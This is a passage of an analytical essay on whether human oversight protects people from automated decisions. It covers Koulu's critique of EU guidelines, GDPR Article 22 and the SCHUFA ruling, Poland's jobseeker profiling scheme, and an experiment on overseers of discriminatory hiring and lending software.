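She also quotes the group's statement that organisations may need oversight "to support other safety and control measures", which makes oversight one measure among several. The rule that weaker oversight requires more testing also suggests this.

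Koulu's reading of the passage on autonomy also has a logical problem. She takes the experts to mean that an organisation with human oversight needs nothing else. They wrote that respect for autonomy "means securing human oversight", which implies that oversight is necessary but not that it is enough, just as saying that being a good host means feeding your guests doesn't imply that guests need only food.

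Other readers of the Guidelines did not share Koulu's impression. In *Ethics guidelines for “trustworthy AI”*, a briefing for the think tank cep, Gasparotti and Hoffmann describe the Guidelines as having seven key requirements. Larsson thinks the Guidelines centre on accountability, human centricity, transparency and privacy.

Koulu could answer that her method looks for what people take for granted, which may include things they would deny if asked. A building firm, for example, can declare that safety depends on many measures and then spend its whole budget on helmets. But the firm's budget is evidence of what it assumes, and Koulu has no comparable evidence because she chose oversight as her starting point. Had she started from the privacy requirement, she would have found that the assumed problem was misuse of data, and had she started from the non-discrimination requirement, she would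 have found that it was bias. She acknowledges that the documents contain other accounts of the problem and that an analyst may have to apply the method more than once. Applying it once can show what the experts thought oversight was for, but not that they thought nothing else was necessary.

### What survives

Koulu therefore overstates her case when she writes that the Guidelines imply human control is enough. Her evidence about overseers still matters, and it raises a problem for the same rule that counts against her reading.

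The rule requires an organisation to test more where oversight is weaker, so the organisation has to know how strong its oversight is. A bank that treats every signature from its clerk as a real check will overestimate its oversight and test its software too little. Errors that the clerk misses then harm customers, because the bank does not look for them anywhere else. An organisation can make this mistake even if it does not believe that human control is sufficient, because it may still overestimate its own overseers. Larsson makes a related complaint about AI ethics guidelines in general, which he finds "often procedurally weak", with high aims and little detail about how to put them into practice.

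Koulu's worry about fairness to the overseer does not depend on the sufficiency claim. Even if an organisation has seven safeguards and they all fail, the person who signed the decision is the easiest to blame.

Koulu is more cautious in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, where she thinks human oversight "as such" is unlikely to solve the problems that algorithms cause. This claim is easier to defend than her earlier reading of the Guidelines.

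### Discretion and being heard

In this second article, published in December 2020, Koulu turns to courts and public offices. She asks what people contribute to legal decisions, and so what might be lost if judges and caseworkers became overseers of software. She answers that they exercise discretion and meet the people whose cases they decide.

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to judge what the law requires in a particular case, especially an unusual one. Suppose a man loses his housing benefit for returning a form nine days late, having spent those days in intensive care. A caseworker with discretion can accept the form. If software stops the benefit and the caseworker only oversees it, she checks the deadline, the date on the form and the rule, and finds all three correct. Her job is to catch the software's errors, but it has worked as intended, so she has nothing to correct. Unless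 she can also make exceptions, the man is worse off than he was when caseworkers made the decision.

Koulu acknowledges that statutes, internal guidelines and office habits limited what caseworkers could do long before computers arrived. She also accepts that discretion can become arbitrary, which is why the law requires decision-makers to give reasons.

Koulu is more worried about what happens when efficiency becomes the main aim. She cites the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who suggests that the pauses and delays reformers want to remove from court procedure may give judges the time they need to think. She also cites Kenneth Laudon's 1974 study of computers in American public administration. It found that projects tended to focus on cost savings, central control and surveillance of staff when an outside authority set their aims, but tended to improve the quality of an office's work when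 the office set the aims itself. Whether caseworkers keep their discretion may therefore depend on who sets the aims for the software.

The meeting, by contrast, matters because it lets the person affected speak. Koulu draws on research by the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler into what makes a procedure feel fair. Judges show that they have listened by giving written reasons, but whether the people involved feel heard depends more on whether they could speak their mind. The man who was in intensive care may want to tell somebody what happened even if he loses. An official who reviews his file in private puts a human in the loop but doesn't give him that chance.

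The Commission did not fill this gap in its White Paper on AI of February 2020, an early outline of the law to come. It described four forms that human oversight might take:

- A person reviews and confirms an output before it takes effect, as with the refusal of a social security benefit.
- A person can review the output afterwards, as with the refusal of a credit card.
- A person monitors the system while it runs and can stop it.
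- The designers build in limits on how the system may operate.

Koulu objects that this does not specify what must happen between the system and the overseer for the result to count as protection. None of the four forms, as she describes them, requires the overseer to speak to the applicant. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer. Where it permits a fully automated decision with serious consequences, the person concerned generally has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

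A right to be heard need not mean a conversation for everyone. Koulu points out that courts and agencies already make routine decisions with almost no discretion, and that most civil cases end in written proceedings without a court hearing. In her words, "the human is already out of the loop". A mother who receives the child benefit she applied for does not need to discuss it. Discretion and a hearing become crucial in exceptional circumstances.

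Somebody has to recognise an exceptional case, but software that records only when a form arrived cannot detect that its sender was in hospital. The simplest solution is to let the man explain this himself to an official with the authority to act on it.

### Why people want a human in charge anyway

Human control is popular partly because it is convenient. The law already assumes human decision-makers, so requiring one changes little. Programmers can easily add an approval step, and an inspector can check the log to confirm that somebody pressed the button. But neither the approval step nor the log shows that the person looked at the case. Koulu warns that oversight could turn into "an empty procedural shell" that is easy to verify but protects nobody.

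Relying on human control is also politically easier than the alternative, which Koulu sees as a gruelling public debate about how technology should change society and who holds power in it. Laudon thought computers appealed to administrative reformers in the 1960s and 1970s for a similar reason, because they offered the prospect of a more rational government without a fight over what government was for.

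Koulu's deeper explanation is that human control makes decisions seem legitimate. The law treats only people and organisations with legal personhood as capable of making decisions. Traditionally, a ruling is justified because a person considered the case and can give reasons. Koulu therefore suggests that policymakers may want humans in the loop "to provide legitimacy", whether or not those humans are good at catching errors.

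Legitimacy can mean that people accept a decision, or that they have good reason to accept it. An official's signature may well lead an applicant to accept a decision. But if the official never read the file, the signature gives the applicant no good reason to accept it, and may only discourage her from complaining. This seems to be Koulu's concern when she says that policymakers use human control to justify more automation.

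According to Koulu, the philosopher John Danaher holds that a legitimate procedure must allow for human participation and comprehension, and that reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits active participation. This standard is stricter than the one most oversight schemes apply. For example, a clerk who approves scores he cannot explain participates without understanding the decision, while the applicant neither participates nor understands it.

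An obvious objection to Danaher is that many applicants might reasonably prefer an automated procedure if it made far fewer mistakes than any procedure people could understand. It is also unclear how much understanding he can demand, since few taxpayers understand all of their country's tax law, and most people do not think this makes every tax bill illegitimate. A more modest version of his view would require that somebody can explain the decision to the person it concerns and has to respond if she objects. That version does not assume that the human makes fewer mistakes than the machine, so it could justify requiring human involvement even where oversight does not improve accuracy, but it would not justify requiring only a human signature.

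Mireille Hildebrandt, who works on law, technology and philosophy, wants to protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable about individual persons". In her view, a person is always more than the data a system holds about them, and people must be able to contest automated decisions made about them.

This is an argument for human involvement, but only partly for human oversight. A caseworker who sees only the form the software processed can't tell that the man was in intensive care, but the man can explain this himself. Marco Almada, a legal scholar whom Koulu cites, proposes "contestability by design", in which developers build people's right to challenge a decision into the system from the start. This could be as simple as a box on the refusal letter where the man can explain why his form was late, and a caseworker who has to read his explanation before his benefit stops.

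## Credit scores and jobseeker profiles: decisions that a person only signs

When the expert group wrote its Guidelines, people in the EU already had a right against some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly serious way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

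An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. The right to human intervention and to contest the result applies when the organisation relies on a contract or consent.

### How a signature can remove a right

Article 22 can bring a human into a decision in two ways, with very different effects on the loan applicant with 41 points.

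Suppose the bank's software refuses her and nobody at the bank looks at her file. If the bank relies on the contract exception, she can demand that a person reconsider, and she can tell that person that the unpaid phone bill belongs to the previous tenant. Now suppose the bank pays a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. The bank can then argue that its decisions are no longer based "solely" on automated processing, so Article 22 does not apply. Under other parts of the GDPR, she could still ask for a copy of her data and have the bill corrected. But the bank would not have to let her contest the refusal with anyone, so she could be worse off than if it had employed no clerk.

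As early as 2018, Europe's data protection authorities issued guidelines that warn organisations not to invent human involvement to escape Article 22, and ask for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The applicant cannot check whether the reviewer had either, since she sees only a letter with a name at the bottom. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws deal with human oversight to some extent but neglect its quality.

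### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the result to banks and other businesses. A lender refused credit to a consumer, known in the case as OQ, because of a SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain how it had arrived at the score and to erase some of the data. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which declined to act, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

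That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled that it can in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), issued on 7 December. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the words quoted by the National Law Review, to establish, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA had argued that it decided nothing, because any harm to the consumer came from the lender's own independent decision. The argument has some merit, but according to the Wiesbaden court, lenders refused consumers with too low a score in almost every case.

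The Court reached this result by applying the three conditions of Article 22. First, there must be a decision, and the Court read that word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was easy to establish because software produced the score. Third, the decision must affect the person seriously, which it does if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal.

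The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA would not have to explain them, because it would not have made an automated decision.

The judgment makes the clerk's signature much less important. If he confirms every refusal below 50 points, the score in effect determines the outcome. The EDPS similarly advises, as good practice rather than law, that an organisation should treat a system as if it were operating on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

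The Court set no threshold for "strongly". Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), a law firm's summary, uses the phrase "determining role" for the score, which is not much more precise. A bank that combines the score with an interview and three payslips may fall outside the rule, but merely claiming to do so should not be enough. The Court also left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to examine whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring.

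Even where Article 22 clearly applies to the agency, an employee there can remove the incorrect phone bill and recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan. The applicant still needs somebody at the bank to reopen her file.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in Austria, where a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. The woman with 41 points might first hear about the phone bill through such an explanation.

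### What counts as a real review

In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice considered how closely the outcome follows the score. Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered what human reviewers did at Uber. After its software flagged drivers, Uber suspected them of fraud and deactivated their accounts, so they could no longer work on the platform. The company said that a specialised team examined such cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges regarded the review as little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that its reviewers had the knowledge to assess the cases or any real influence on the outcome, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person.

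Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible, since only Uber could say who had looked at a driver's file and for how long. The Amsterdam approach is also fairer to good reviewers. Someone who reads every file and agrees with the software 99 times out of 100 is not rubber-stamping, but the results alone cannot show this. If courts looked only at results, a bank could make its clerks look independent by telling them to reverse five randomly chosen refusals a month, even if nobody read the files.

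In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would begin with the cases in which full automation is allowed, instead of with a right not to be subject to it. It would also make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present an applicant can argue that automation is not "necessary" when a clerk could do the job just as well.

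She would lose that argument under the proposal, but would keep the right to demand human intervention afterwards. The change might even reduce the number of decisions that a person signs without really reviewing them, because a bank that may lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to pay somebody to approve them. Whether applicants would gain depends on how many object, and on whether the person who reconsiders their case has more time than the clerk did.

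### How Poland profiled its unemployed

Courts rarely see how thousands of officials use a recommendation. Poland's experiment with profiling unemployed people provides such evidence, because the labour ministry recorded every time a member of staff disagreed with the software.

The scheme began in 2014 as part of a reform of the country's almost 350 job centres. Money for training and subsidised work was scarce, and officials had previously distributed it among broad groups defined by law, such as the long-term unemployed. Policymakers criticised the officials for acting arbitrarily and favouring the easiest cases. The ministry promised a more objective method.

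*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the software worked. It used 24 questions and answered eight from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment. A counsellor asked the rest in an interview and ticked the answers on a fixed list. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points. The software added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", and compared the totals with fixed limits. It used no machine learning, and anyone with the scoring sheet could have done the calculation by hand.

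The result was one of three profiles. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, gives the share of people in each.

| Profile | Share | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| I: likely to find work soon | 2% | A limited choice, including money to start a business |
| II: in need of some support | 65% | The widest range of training, placements and subsidies |
| III: furthest from a job | 33% | None of the regular programmes, only optional or outsourced ones that job centres seldom offered |

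Most people given Profile III therefore got no help, and they could not appeal against the profile. Some did not know about it. One man told the researchers that he had answered the questions without being told what they were for and never heard which profile he got. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers because it feared that people would cheat.

Formally, a counsellor made the final decision and could replace the software's profile with another. She was therefore a human in the loop for every decision, in the terms of the 2019 Guidelines. But according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, the law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's result or demand human intervention.

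### Six changes in a thousand

Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of all profiles, according to an early ministry figure that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report. Of the counsellors, 49.3 per cent had changed at least one profile. The share of changed profiles later rose but stayed below 4 per cent.

Lack of time explains part of this. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. According to ministry statistics, the average interview in December of that year lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes at most, which is too short to find out why a person has turned down two jobs. The interviews also often took place in shared offices, where people may not want to talk about an illness or a debt.

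Changing a profile also took more work than accepting it. A counsellor who accepted the profile could move on to the next person. If she changed it, she had to type a justification, which the ministry could later inspect. The software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes. Such a record can reasonably be defended, since an official who can change results without giving reasons can also do favours for friends. But the ministry asked for reasons only when the counsellor changed the profile. It could have required a justification for every profile III, whether the software or the counsellor had chosen it, because people given that profile lost help.

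The software let counsellors override its results, but many had less authority in practice. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

According to the EDPS, counsellors had too little training and no clear guidance on when to depart from the software's result, and the software presented its output in a way that made it hard to judge whether the profile suited the person. The ministry's handbook described one situation in which a counsellor might change the profile, when she sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers. This encouraged counsellors to look for people who were pretending, but it didn't help them notice when the questionnaire had misrepresented someone.

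Finally, the reform gave job centres with good results extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. This encouraged them to spend on the people most likely to find work. If a counsellor moved a hard-to-place man from profile III to profile II, he gained the right to apply for help, but her office had little to gain from granting it.

### Distrust without disagreement

Like the Robodebt staff with their targets, counsellors could approve a result without automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to override the profiles even though they were critical of the algorithm. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch. (GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the same figure as a share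 of staff.)

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human cognition and neglected the conditions in which officials work. She sorts those conditions into four types: policy, organisational, professional and technological. The Polish evidence supports her, at least for this system, but it does not rule out psychological causes. Working conditions and psychology can reinforce each other, and the EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse.

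A trial could separate the two causes. Counsellors would have half an hour for each person, would not have to write a justification, and would be promised that no manager would complain. If they then changed many more profiles, the cause was mainly organisational. If they still accepted profiles that their own notes contradicted, they might need a different kind of help, such as a form on which they record their own judgment before the software shows its result. The ministry never ran such a trial, so nobody knows how much each cause contributed to the 0.58 per cent figure.

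Counsellors did influence the profiles, though, by choosing which answers to tick, which the override figure doesn't measure. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor explained that for a homeless person she ticked "too much competition" if employers objected to the missing address, and "lack of job search skills" if the problem was hygiene. Another question was about what people were prepared to do to find work. If a woman said she would commute three hours a day, but only for a good wage, the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether to count that as a yes.

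Some counsellors went further and made sure that a homeless person was placed in profile III regardless of his answers. Others, according to Niklas, adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person hoped for. The software recorded all of these profiles as ordinary results that a human had accepted.

So human control in the job centres was stronger than it appears from the figures, but it was of little use as a safeguard. It depended on which counsellor a person met. The person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and nobody could review a decision that looked as though the software had made it. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation that studied statistics from 100 job centres and interviewed officials and unemployed people, recommended a right to appeal against the profile, which would have covered the counsellor's choices as well as the software's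 result.

### Could the profiles have been right?

A low override rate does not prove that oversight failed. If the software had chosen the wrong profile for six people in every thousand, and counsellors had corrected all six, the override rate would be only 0.6 per cent even though oversight was perfect. Similarly, the EDPS reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone does not show whether they followed it too often.

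Only a separate check on the errors can settle this. An organisation could have experienced staff reassess a few hundred cases without seeing the software's result. It could also plant errors, as in X-ray security screening, where software adds images of fictional threats to real scans at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener spots them. A ministry could add invented jobseekers with obviously wrong profiles to the queue and count how many of those profiles the counsellors correct.

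*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) would require agencies to provide such evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The paper surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so oversight gives a false sense of security and makes faulty systems look legitimate. This requirement is demanding, but the two checks above would cost a ministry very little compared with a national IT system.

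There are strong reasons to doubt that the Polish profiles were right. By law, a profile was supposed to match the help on offer to the person's needs. But Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the ministry built the algorithm without any statistical analysis of people's needs or their chances of finding work. Officials agreed on the questions and points in discussion. A statistician then adjusted the formula so that about 20 per cent of people would fall into profile I, 60 per cent into profile II and 20 per cent into profile III. The reasons recorded in internal documents include "practical, economic and strategic considerations".

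The ministry later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and expected this to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, hundreds of thousands of people, although their needs had not changed. Either a great many profiles had been wrong, before or after the adjustment, or the limits between the profiles were a way to ration money. If they were rationing, a counsellor could not have checked them however much time she had, because talking to a man can help her find out whether he is able to work, but not whether he belongs among the 15 per cent whom the ministry has decided not to help.

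### How the scheme ended

Panoptykon had to go to court to get the scoring rules from the ministry. In 2016 an administrative court ruled that the algorithm was public information. Once the rules were public, unemployed people could understand their profiles better, and some learned which answers to give.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office then examined the job centres and, according to AlgorithmWatch, found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, patterns that no counsellor could have seen from her own interviews.

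Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in court on narrower grounds. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the profiling could use, rather than leave this to a ministerial regulation. The judges did not need to decide whether counsellors had real control over the profiles. By then most job centres wanted the scheme changed. The government could have tried to repair it with a new statute, but chose to abolish profiling by December 2019.

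## Hiring and lending experiments: whether overseers correct a discriminatory system

Every counsellor in the Polish job centres used the profiling software, so nobody could compare their choices with those they would have made without it. An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, allows this comparison. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes how 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks chose between applicants. Some had advice from fair software, some from discriminatory software, and some had none. They often rejected the advice, but rejected fair advice as readily as discriminatory advice.

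### How the experiment worked

Experimental economists try not to deceive their participants, so the team needed real applicants. In February 2023 it recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany and gave them two tasks. For the hiring scenario, they added up as many rows of four small numbers as they could in five minutes, completing 61 on average. For the lending scenario, they decided how much they would repay of a loan of 100 points, worth 4.30 euros, that grew to 300 points. They could repay any amount from 0 to 300 points, and repaid 108 on average.

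The team then trained software to predict who would be in the top 30 per cent on each task. The fair version used an applicant's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory version also used gender and nationality. It gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians.

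"Fair" here means only that the software did not use gender or nationality. Both versions gave better grades to people with high incomes, so if women in the sample earned less than men, even the fair version would have given women lower grades on average. The team had first tried a standard toolkit for removing bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. It then left both out, which reduced the software's accuracy from about 91 per cent to 84.5 per cent.

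The professionals took part online between June and August 2023. Half worked in personnel and half in banking, and half came from each country. The team gave 474 the fair software, 477 the discriminatory software and 460 no software. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality, but not both. Personnel staff earned more if the person they hired did more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. The average payment was 6.00 euros in personnel and 4.40 euros in banking.

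The researchers told users of the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and asked questions to check that users had understood. For each pair, the screen showed a grade for every characteristic, from a double minus to a double plus, and an overall grade. A banker could see that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman, and was free to choose her anyway.

### Whom the professionals chose

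Without software, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54 per cent of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. Being a woman helped an applicant more than moving up one level in education or in the interview score. Yet 51 per cent of the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred men. Nationality mattered mostly to the Germans. The team's estimates imply that German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44 per cent of the time, whereas Italian professionals chose each nationality about equally often.

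The software's advice had a weak effect. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They did not follow the fair software more often than the discriminatory one, contrary to the team's preregistered prediction.

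The discriminatory grades still influenced whom the professionals chose. They chose Italian applicants less often when using the discriminatory software, and the change was largest among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. German professionals continued to favour Germans when using the fair software.

The results for gender are less clear. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), reports that a preference for women disappeared with the fair software and became discrimination against women with the discriminatory software. The detailed results of the 2025 report support a narrower finding, which is safer to rely on. With the discriminatory software, only male professionals discriminated against women, and across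 the whole group the software mainly reduced the disadvantage that men had faced.

A program that favoured men partly offset a human preference for women. This was luck, since the same program made things worse for Italians, and an employer can't count on its staff and software having opposite biases.

The professionals also gained almost nothing from the advice:

| Average result per applicant | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
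|---|---|---|
| Chosen without software | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with fair software | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by fair software | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Chosen with discriminatory software | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by discriminatory software | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Professionals who decided alone did no better than picking applicants at random, and those with software did no better than those without it. They would have earned more by following the software, especially the discriminatory version. The table may exaggerate that advantage, because the software was trained on the same 528 people it then scored.

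The warning about discrimination also did not change what the professionals thought of the software. Those who used the discriminatory version rated it no less fair than the others rated the fair version. People who reported relying on the software were no more likely to have followed it. A bank will therefore learn little about how carefully its clerks check the scores by asking them.

The team also tested whether a fair program might help a prejudiced person to discriminate. Suppose a manager will hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man, and she is actually one point better. If he has to guess, he may overestimate her lead and hire her, but if accurate software shows him the exact figure, he will choose the man every time. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this effect, since the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with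 software as without it.

### What the professionals said in interviews

The researchers interviewed thirteen of the participants for an hour each, and seven of them later joined group discussions. Most liked using AI at work. They were happy to let it process data, less happy to let it guide a decision, and least willing to let it judge "soft" qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They thought they were better than software at seeing what was special about a case.

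They distinguished between their own prejudices, those of their organisation and those of society. But they saw their job as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

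Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but their comments about loyalty suggest a problem that better software would not solve. Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer must have fitting intentions, and a loan officer who thinks fairness is her employer's responsibility may lack them even if she is not prejudiced. She is unlikely to object if the bank accepts a score that marks down foreigners.

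### What carries over to real offices

The EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre's own unit for this work, first emphasised that overseers in the experiment "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024). It later concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). These conclusions are compatible, because people who ignore most advice regardless of its quality are not filtering out the bad advice.

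The experiment is strong evidence against the belief that discrimination disappears once a person has the final say. It used working professionals, real applicants and real money, and the team published its data and analysis plan. It is much weaker evidence that overseers cannot prevent discrimination, because the researchers did not ask participants to do so, whereas the AI Act's overseers are supposed to protect fundamental rights. They told participants that they were free to depart from the software's grades, and paid them for picking applicants who performed well. The discriminatory software was also the more accurate of the two systems, so following it would have earned participants the most.

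The task was also odd for professionals. A personnel manager with twenty years' experience has no special insight into who can add up quickly, and knowing an applicant's age and income hardly helps. All the characteristics together explained only about 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in choices made without software, so most of the professionals' choices were close to guesses. In a real appointment the manager would read a CV, meet the candidate and perhaps have to justify the choice to a colleague. This might make discrimination less likely, but it would also make a discriminatory choice easier to justify on other grounds.

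The researchers may also have encouraged some of the discrimination they measured. Before the choices began, they asked the professionals how important gender was and, unless the answer was "irrelevant", whether they preferred men or women. They then displayed the answers in a table. Few employers would ask their staff this, and someone who has just seen "Gender: High, Male" on the screen might feel invited to act on it.

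The most important difference between the experiment and an ordinary office is that agreeing with the software saved no effort, because the professionals had to click on one applicant either way. No supervisor would ask them why, either. They went against the software's clearest recommendations about 45 per cent of the time. In the Polish job centres, where disagreeing took extra work, counsellors at first changed fewer than 1 per cent of profiles. These figures come from very different tasks and don't predict what will happen in a particular bank, but they suggest that the share of recommendations people reject depends heavily on how much effort or explanation rejection requires.

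According to Kaya and Bogers (2026), who work at the Danish job site Jobindex and the IT University of Copenhagen, few studies compare the fairness of people alone, AI alone and the two together, despite a large literature on fair hiring software.

### When people and software do worse together

There is much more research on accuracy. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined the results of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", summarises the findings. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in tasks that required a decision and rose in tasks that required creating something. Combining people and AI helped when the AI was not the better of the two, but when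 it was, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting the software's mistakes, while people who are worse at it overrule the software when it is right. The Joint Research Centre's results fit this explanation, since the software predicted sums and repayments better than the professionals did, and they lost most of that advantage when they made the decisions.

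The meta-analysis, however, sets a demanding standard by comparing the human and software together with whichever does better alone. Suppose a clerk makes the right decision in 70 of 100 cases, the software in 90, and the clerk with the software in 85. The pair does worse than the software alone, but 15 more applicants get the right decision than with the clerk alone. If the law or common decency rules out leaving the decision to software, the clerk alone is the fairer comparison.

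Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this does not follow from the findings they describe. If the software improves from 90 to 98 right decisions and the clerk using it improves from 85 to 91, the clerk reduces accuracy by more than before, but outcomes have still improved. As software improves, it becomes harder to justify the review on grounds of accuracy.

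### When review reduces errors

A reviewer who corrects a system's mistakes can still increase the total if he also overturns enough correct decisions. Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A clerk reviews them all and corrects half of the mistakes, leaving 25. If he also overturns 2 per cent of the 950 right decisions, he adds 19 mistakes, and the total falls from 50 to 44. If he overturns 4 per cent of them, he adds 38, and the total rises to 63.

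In general, let *e* be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that he wrongly overturns. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors the clerk misses, and the second is the errors he creates. Review reduces errors only if he corrects more than he creates, that is, if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time makes 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so the clerk must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If he corrects half the errors, review helps only if he overturns fewer than about 2.6 per cent of the correct decisions.

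An overseer has less room to improve on the software's decisions when the software is more accurate. The table is for a hypothetical overseer who always corrects half of the software's errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct decisions.

| Software's error rate | Error rate after review | Most correct decisions he could overturn without making things worse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.6% | 12.5% |
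| 5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The same person who nearly halves the errors of poor software more than doubles those of very good software. He is just as good at his job, but there are fewer mistakes for him to catch and more correct decisions for him to overturn. His performance may also change with the software. As Bainbridge warned, he gets less practice when the software rarely fails, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. But he may also learn to trust the software and overturn fewer of its correct decisions, which would help.

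The formula also shows why it matters that the professionals treated fair and discriminatory advice alike. An overseer who cannot tell right decisions from wrong ones will overturn the same share of each. If he overturns 10 per cent of all decisions, an error rate of 5 per cent rises to 14 per cent. The experiment did not measure *d* and *f*, since not every recommendation by the discriminatory software was discriminatory, but it did show that willingness to disagree with software is not a safeguard by itself.

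### Explanations, training and a different division of work

Organisations have to help overseers tell good advice from bad, and explaining the software may not be enough. The professionals had an explanation on the screen, with a grade for each characteristic, but it did not make them follow the fair software more than the discriminatory one. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in the field published in The Parliament Magazine, describes a separate experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though they used the algorithm over several rounds and had an explanation of how it worked. The piece also mentions successes, such as child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

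The child welfare experts presumably had information about the families that the algorithm lacked. A banker can learn from an explanation that the software marked an applicant down for her nationality, but not whether she will repay. He needs information of his own to judge that, such as a payslip or a conversation with her.

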